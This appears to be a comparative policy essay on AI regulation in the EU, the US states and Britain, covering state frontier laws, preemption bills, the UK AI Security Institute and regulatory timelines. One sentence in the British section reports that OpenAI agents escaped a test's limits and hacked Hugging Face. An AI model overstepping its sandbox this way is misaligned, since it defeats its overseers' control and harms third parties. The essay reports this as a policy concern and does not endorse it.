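New York and Illinois copied SB 53 before anyone could know whether it worked. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a few days before SB 53 took effect, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 about five months after that. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The later states learned how to draft such a law, what a governor would sign and what the companies would tolerate, but not what makes AI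 safer. That knowledge is still useful, and much of it came from SB 1047's failure.

Another problem is that states can serve as laboratories only if researchers can compare their results. If one state required bias tests for hiring software and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare how employers in the two states treated applicants. They can't do that with frontier models, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state. If Anthropic or OpenAI becomes more careful after 2028, comparing states won't show whether the Illinois audits were the reason. The audits may still teach researchers a good deal, since SB 315 requires companies to publish information about the results.

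### Colorado's law

Colorado tried to regulate uses of AI instead of the largest models. Its 2024 AI Act was the nearest American equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules. It applied to systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. If the Lyon company had sold its CV-ranking tool to a large employer in Denver, both companies would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination. The employer would also have had to assess the tool's effects every year and give rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to appeal. Each violation could have cost up to $20,000.

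None of these duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before its planned start in February 2026. They could not agree on the changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

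Supporters of the American system can count this as a kind of success. Colorado's leaders decided they had asked for too much and changed the law, and companies in the other 49 states never had to prepare for the original version. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill in March 2025.

But Colorado's experiment ended before the original duties took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits President Trump's Executive Order 14365 with helping to roll back or narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order can explain only part of what happened in Colorado, because the state first delayed its law four months before the order. The main influences on the state's decision were lobbying, lawsuits and worries about cost, since it had no evidence of how the law worked in practice.

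### Regulation by lawsuit

Courts can act without any new law. Someone who has suffered a loss sues, and a judge applies existing rules on copyright, negligence, discrimination or defective products. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, which a regulator with a small staff might never think to ask for. If the company loses, it pays damages, which gives its competitors a reason to avoid the same conduct.

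In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a federal court in San Francisco in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites, and it had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent library and used some of them to train Claude. The judge, William Alsup, had no AI statute to apply, so he used the doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Fair use depends partly on the purpose of the copying and on whether it damages the market for the original.

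In June 2025 Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately. Training was fair use, because the model learned from the books to write something different, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with a single digital copy. Building a permanent library from pirated books was not fair use, and Alsup ordered a trial on that part of the case.

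Copyright law sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The case eventually covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to more than $70 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement came 13 months after the first filing, and the sum is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

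The case showed that taking books from pirate sites can be very expensive, but it did not settle whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work in general. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted work would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. The settlement covered only Anthropic's past conduct and left the authors free to sue over Claude's output.

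Lawsuits could also help rejected job applicants find out whether a screening tool was biased. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a supplier of screening software may be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that use it. In May 2025 the judge let applicants over 40 pursue an age discrimination claim together. A group claim gives lawyers a reason to obtain the records that would show any pattern of discrimination.

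Courts are much less suited to the harms that SB 53 and its successors address. Those laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Compensation is a poor remedy for deaths on that scale, and a company might not have enough money to pay it. The case for the American approach therefore depends on the state laws as well as the courts.

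### The patchwork objection

Companies complain that state experimentation leaves them with many different sets of rules to follow. An employer that used the Lyon company's tool in New York City would need an independent bias audit every year. In Chicago it would have to follow an Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring, which requires notice to applicants, and in Denver it would have to prepare for Colorado's new notice requirements. President Trump made the same complaint in November 2025, when he called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

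The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on how much state laws slow the adoption of AI, which is disputed.

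Even lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about how bad the patchwork of state laws is. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say that SB 315 adds to an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that together they form a national standard. Both views can be right, because state laws on frontier developers largely match, while those on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes do not.

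The argument that a state's mistakes stay within its borders becomes weaker, however, the more the frontier laws work as a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules wherever their customers are, which would be a domestic version of the Brussels effect. A badly designed audit requirement in Illinois would then affect products in Texas and Florida, whose voters had no say in it. The mistake would still be easier to fix than one in the AI Act, because a single legislature could repeal the requirement.

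### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws altogether by putting a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November. They hoped to add it to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December.

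Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's money that does not pay for building networks. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

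EPIC's director, Alan Butler, correctly argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, but the order does not claim to repeal any. The administration argues that existing federal law already overrides some state rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as invalid to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement was still a proposal as of 29 November 2026, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling.

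The order has had an effect even without a court ruling, because a legislature may back down to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funds. The administration has also intervened directly in state politics. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier bill much like SB 53 that also required companies with popular chatbots to have child protection plans. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June the White House offered Congress a deal that would combine preemption with federal laws on children's online safety, AI imitations of real people and age checks (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). Congress has not passed any such package.

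### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a federal law was the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on the use of AI.

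A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, though Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, because states could no longer go further than Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also said the draft's language might cover the three frontier laws.

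Obernolte and Trahan then took out the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It has three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
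- A company with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must in addition give a federally licensed verification body continuous access to its records.

The verification body would go further than an Illinois auditor by judging whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The summary gives no method for weighing those benefits against a small chance of mass death. If the body found an imminent danger, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with a right of appeal to the courts.

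The bill is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would displace. Its ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, and breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. The spending test would also cover a new company that raised $2 billion for research but had only $60 million in revenue. SB 53 would exempt that company from its main duties, however powerful its model.

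Section 9 of the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which suggests that the bill would affect existing laws despite the word "new". Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

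Trahan changed course on 19 November, after Democrats won the next House in the midterm elections. Trahan's new summary of the bill calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, Illinois could keep its 72 hours, but California's 15 days would be too long. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require broader but less frequent audits, and the summary leaves open who would decide whether that counts as more protective, a question Broadband Breakfast has raised.

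The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House referred it to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast's late-November accounts of the dispute mention no preemption clause in this year's defence bill, and the outlet expects the argument to continue in the new House. Any bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, thinks preemption cannot pass without a bipartisan compromise and may fail even with one.

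### The states' reply

State lawmakers reply that Congress wants to remove their laws before replacing them. On 16 June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, warning that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court to attack other state laws. The worry is reasonable, because a state rule about how a chatbot treats children may require changes to the model itself, and a company could then argue that the rule is about development. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by expressly protecting laws about minors, laws about the use of AI and laws that apply to everyone.

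The signers included Republicans, among them Fiefia, who defeated a sitting state senator in a Utah primary a week later with 69.5% of the vote. His win suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI rules and survive politically, though one primary doesn't prove that voters care about the subject. Democrats govern all three states that have passed frontier laws, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classes the sponsorship of the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan.

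States are also trying to make their laws more alike without waiting for the federal government. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democrat from Vermont, lead a national task force of younger lawmakers on AI policy, and Fiefia has said they are working together because of concern about a patchwork of state laws. The three frontier laws already share their scope, definitions and main duties. The original Section 9 would have removed these laws, which are the most consistent part of American AI law. The bill would have kept the differing state rules on how employers, landlords and hospitals use AI, so a company with a hiring tool would have faced as many sets of rules as before.

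## The case for Britain's existing regulators and testing institute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act or SB 53. Defenders of its approach think it can manage without one, because much of what people fear from AI is already illegal. A bank that turns down borrowers because they are women breaks the law whether it relies on a manager, a spreadsheet or a neural network. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that companies have the same legal duties whether they use AI or an older statistical method (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A law that applied only to AI would also need a definition of AI, and companies near the boundary would dispute whether it covered them.

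The government has also built a team of scientists who test the most powerful models, so that ministers can learn about the risks before they write a law. This approach is close to the informal style that Vogel found in British environmental policy in the 1980s.

### Five principles

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the approach in March 2023 in a white paper, which is a formal statement of policy. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

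- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible for it should keep checking its risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation uses AI on them and be able to find out roughly how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
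- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who is responsible for the system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

The principles have no legal force. In the white paper, the government said it expected Parliament to later require regulators to take them into account, but Parliament has not done so. A company that ignores the fairness principle breaks the law only if it also breaches an older law, such as the Equality Act.

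The main advantage is that each regulator can decide what the principles mean in its own field. Software that diagnoses disease usually counts as a medical device and has to meet safety requirements before a hospital can buy it, while software that recommends films needs no such checks. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd said consistency is not always the most important aim (Hansard, 2026). An energy regulator, for example, also has to think about cutting carbon emissions. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

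In May 2024, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this approach the right one. But the committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers proved too weak.

### The hiring tool in Britain

Suppose the Lyon company sells its CV-ranking tool to an employer in Leeds. Britain has no regulator for recruitment, but two regulators with economy-wide powers can act: the data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

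Data protection law requires the employer to assess the risks to applicants before using the tool, keep their data secure and tell them how it uses the data. The employer has further duties when it makes an important decision without meaningful human involvement. If 200 people apply and the recruiter looks only at the tool's top five, software alone has probably rejected the other 195. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the employer to tell those applicants about the decision, let them contest it and let them ask for a person to step in.

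Fairness falls mainly under equality law. If the tool scores people with career gaps lower, it will probably disadvantage women, and the employer would have to show that this scoring is a proportionate means of finding good staff. The same test would apply to a human recruiter who rejected every CV with a gap. A woman who believes the tool kept her from getting a job can take the employer to an employment tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate.

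British regulators have used these powers on hiring software. In 2024 the ICO audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The EU's high-risk duties for such tools do not apply until December 2027, so Britain acted about three years earlier in this field without an AI law.

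But an audit by consent is much weaker than a legal duty, and British regulators mostly check AI systems after companies have started using them. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block a risky system in advance, Narayan pointed to the conditions on automated decisions and acknowledged that most other rules rely on checks after release. Rejected applicants also have to suspect that an AI tool was involved before they can complain about it. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that young people were missing out on shortlists without knowing that AI had rejected them.

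British law also puts most of the responsibility on the employer in Leeds, who knows the least about how the tool works. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to their customers, who are often less able to find and fix a fault. The AI Act deals with this better because it gives the Lyon company its own duties.

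### A testing institute without a statute

Ministers can set up a team of civil servants without a new law. Sunak's government did this in November 2023, when it launched the AI Safety Institute alongside an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce in the science department and could start work immediately, nine months before the AI Act entered into force. Labour kept it after the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

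AISI studies the most capable models, often before their release. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it might escape its developer's control, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. They share their findings with the developer, so that it can fix problems before launch, and with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre.

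According to Baroness Lloyd, AISI had tested more than 30 models by June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and government institutes in other countries, including the American one, have adopted it. AISI does not fill the gap in the hiring case, because ministers said when they renamed it that it would not focus on bias.

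AISI's greatest success so far was getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in spring 2026 because it was unusually good at hacking. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) point out in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that no other body outside the United States got early access. British officials could examine the model themselves, publish their findings and advise businesses on how to prepare. The EU didn't get early access, even though it had a binding law. This is good evidence that companies value AISI's expertise, which a government can't create by passing a law.

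### Access by consent

No law required Anthropic to share Mythos with AISI. Lord Young, a Conservative peer, took Anthropic's decision as proof that AI companies have commercial reasons to be careful. Earlier in the same debate, the Labour peer Lord Watson had argued that Britain cannot rely on companies to do the right thing, because a future developer may care more about profit.

Some evidence supports Watson's worry. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although this was supposed to be central to its work. MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to allow this testing.

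The US government can also interrupt AISI's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the companies restored access after 17 days, and concludes that AISI can no longer take early access for granted.

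AISI could also be closed as easily as it was created. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that a future government could close it or change its purpose overnight. He drafted a bill to make it an independent body with functions set by statute, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives some private members' bills a place in the queue.

A statute would protect AISI from British ministers, and it could require a reluctant company to hand over a model as a condition of selling it in Britain. It would help less if the US government told a company to withhold a model that British law required it to share, because the company would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch.

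### The bill that never came

The main objection to the British approach is that the government promised to go further. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its planned laws, the government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this wording somewhat more tentative.

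Ministers had planned to publish a short bill around the end of 2024 that would require developers to let AISI test their models. In early 2025 they delayed it, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. That June they postponed it again, until at least the next session of Parliament, and discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright. When that session opened on 13 May 2026, the King's Speech included bills on cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition but none on AI, although Labour had enough votes to pass one throughout this period.

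Lord Holmes tried to fill the gap with a private member's bill. It would have created an AI authority to coordinate the regulators, written principles like those in the white paper into law, and required companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed again when the session ended. Without government support, the bill never reached debate in the Commons.

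The government has passed or proposed laws on particular harms. In February 2026 Narayan told the human rights committee that some AI chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and search engines, and that ministers were seeking powers in a crime bill to bring them under the Act. A defender can cite this as the British method working well, because officials found a specific gap and asked Parliament to close it.

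The 2026 King's Speech also announced the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create sandbox powers across the economy. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a new product under supervision and may relax some rules during the trial. Baroness Lloyd gave the example of laws that assume every vehicle has a human driver, which can stop a company from testing a driverless vehicle. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who advises a law firm on AI policy, objected that, according to the government's briefing notes, a successful trial could lead ministers to switch off a law permanently.

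Sandboxes remove obstacles for companies that want to use AI, which may well be useful, but they would place no requirements on the developers that the 2024 promise was about.

### Reasons for waiting

In the June debate Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, asked Baroness Lloyd why the government had changed its mind. She replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors, and that the government therefore prefers to regulate AI "at the point of use". She added that data protection and online safety law already apply to AI.

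These are good reasons not to copy the AI Act, but they do not explain why ministers dropped a much narrower promise. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the danger comes from the model itself, and no sector regulator is responsible for how a company trains it.

Narayan also argued to the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes so quickly. Experience elsewhere supports this. The EU has had to postpone its high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its law before the main duties took effect. Lord Harper drew a similar lesson from the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass, and warned against still discussing an AI law in seven years' time. But he still favoured a short law requiring existing regulators to apply shared principles.

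Ministers also worry about growth and their relationship with Washington. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, told the Lords that the government fears holding back the economy and points to Europe as a warning. Lord Young thought heavy regulation would make Britain lose its place as the third-ranked country in AI and would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. A British law would also have limited reach, since nearly all the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies.

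The strongest argument for waiting is that the science is immature. A law that requires developers to prove their models safe is of little use if nobody knows how to do that, and AISI's work may show what such a law should require. But some useful duties do not depend on better science, because a company can report a serious incident or give AISI a copy of a model without any agreed method for measuring the model's dangers.

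By October 2026 the delay no longer looked like a settled strategy. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Parliament's committees

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The same month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the incident and what reporting requirements applied to it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

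Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. These proposals would bring Britain much closer to the EU's system. The government missed the two-month deadline to reply.

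The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, looked mainly at frontier models. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), praises AISI but stresses that it is not a regulator. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about a risk.

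The report lists ten gaps. The government has not defined which risks are acceptable, and AISI has no legal right to see a model. Developers do not have to submit their safety claims to independent checks, produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents. No authority has the power to halt a dangerous model. The committee also finds too few controls on models that companies use internally, too few safeguards for open-weight models (which developers can't recall once downloaded), and too little protection for victims and whistleblowers. Even SB 53, the mildest of the American frontier laws, covers incident reports and whistleblowers.

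The committee wants targeted laws to close these gaps, along with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, but it does not reject the British approach altogether. It argues that people will use AI widely only if they trust it, and that Britain could earn a good deal by selling its testing expertise. By this reasoning, a law would make AISI's work more valuable.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

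On 30 November Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other Commons committees. Byrne asked how the government would respond to AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham replied by quoting a letter that AISI had sent the day before. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

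*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the letter also said nobody knows how to ensure that a model always does what its developer intends, and that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The letter helps both sides of the British argument. It shows the value of government scientists who can tell a prime minister bluntly what they think. But it weakens the case for waiting to legislate, because the experts whose work was supposed to come before a law now think that control may fall behind the technology.

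Burnham told the committee that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good, which for Burnham includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

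Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It also announces a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and offers AISI's help to other countries.

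The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it and a British law could not bind developers in California or Beijing. But the G20 cannot pass laws, and because it works by consensus, any member can in effect block an agreement. Any compact that both Washington and Beijing accept may be vague. Britain would also be asking other countries to support incident reports and independent checks that it does not require from AI developers at home. Illinois has already put both into law.

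In its statement, the Prime Minister's Office does not mention a bill on AI developers. It promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours but would not give AISI a right to test models. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. If ministers wait for the Manchester Compact, they will probably not introduce a bill before late 2027, more than three years after Labour promised one.

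## How long each system takes to produce an enforceable rule

Supporters of the British approach say that it can act before a law exists, supporters of the American one say that a state can correct a bad law quickly, and critics of the EU say that it is slow. These claims concern different stretches of time, so it helps to give each stretch a name:

- Response time runs from a technological event, such as the release of ChatGPT, to the first binding rule that deals with it.
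- Passage time runs from the formal proposal of a law to its adoption, counted here as the last signature it needs.
- Lead time runs from adoption to the day when an authority can penalise a violation.
- Repair time runs from the recognition of a fault in a law to the adoption of an amendment.

The figures in brackets in the table are months since the date in the column to the left, to the nearest whole month.

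| Rule | Formal proposal | Adoption | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 (38) | 2 August 2026 (26) |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 (38) | 2 December 2027 (42) |
| Omnibus | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 (8) | In force 27 July 2026 (1); new ban from 2 December 2026 (5) |
| SB 53, California | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 (9) | 1 January 2026 (3) |
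| RAISE Act, New York | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 (9) | 1 January 2027 (12) |
| SB 315, Illinois | 11 May 2026 | 6 July 2026 (2) | 1 January 2027 (6); frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 (18) |
| President Biden's order | None in public | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 (3) |
| UK bill on frontier developers | None; promised 17 July 2024 | None | None |

The dates for California and New York are easy to confirm in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* and BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, respectively. Illinois is harder because SB 315 began as a bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which replaced the entire text with one on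 AI. Counting from 24 January 2025, when LegiScan shows the original bill arriving in the state Senate, would make the passage time 17 months, but most of that time came before the bill dealt with AI.

Ten days later, the Senate passed the new text 52 to 5. The House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its procedural rules, held a committee vote the next day and passed the bill 110 to 0 the day after that. Governor Pritzker signed it eight weeks after the amendment appeared. Illinois could move this fast partly because it borrowed most of its definitions and duties from California, which had spent much longer working them out.

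The nine-month figure for California also slightly understates how long the state took. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the amendments of 5 September 2025 that gave SB 53 its final form, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* records the last Senate vote, 29 to 8, only eight days later. But legislators had already debated much of the subject in SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Counting from then, California took 20 months.

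### From ChatGPT to the first duties

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 eleven months later. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports on safety tests and security measures from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The department imposed this duty by late January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a court fine a company up to $10,000 for wilfully refusing to comply. Probably no model on the market had reached the threshold by then, so the duty mainly affected later models.

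The EU was second. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. California was third. SB 53 took effect after 37 months, on the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Britain has gone 48 months without placing any comparable duty on developers.

California was faster than the EU if speed is measured to the date when the duties became enforceable. The state's attorney general could seek penalties under SB 53 from the day it took effect. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release, so for the first year developers could break the EU's rules without risking a fine under them. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The New York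 and Illinois laws become enforceable 49 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Illinois audit requirement after 61 months.

The US federal government was the first to impose duties and the first to have enforceable ones if President Biden's order counts, but President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. Among rules still in force, the EU's imposed the first duties, while California's were the first to become enforceable.

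The EU also had a head start, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. In June 2023, Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots to its version of the bill, and the EU adopted the final text a year later. Those 12 months are probably the fairest comparison with the American frontier laws. SB 53 alone took 9 months, and California's whole effort took 20.

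In 2026, having a bill already in progress again helped the EU act quickly. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the Omnibus's ban on "nudification" apps to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users were prompting to undress real people in photographs around the start of the year. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus a few weeks earlier for other reasons. The ban has applied since 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal, which is about as long as Biden took to sign an executive order after ChatGPT's release.

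Response times look much shorter if older laws count. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy under the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016. British ministers similarly argue that their regulators can already use existing laws to govern AI. That is a fair argument for privacy or discrimination, but the GDPR does not require a developer to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

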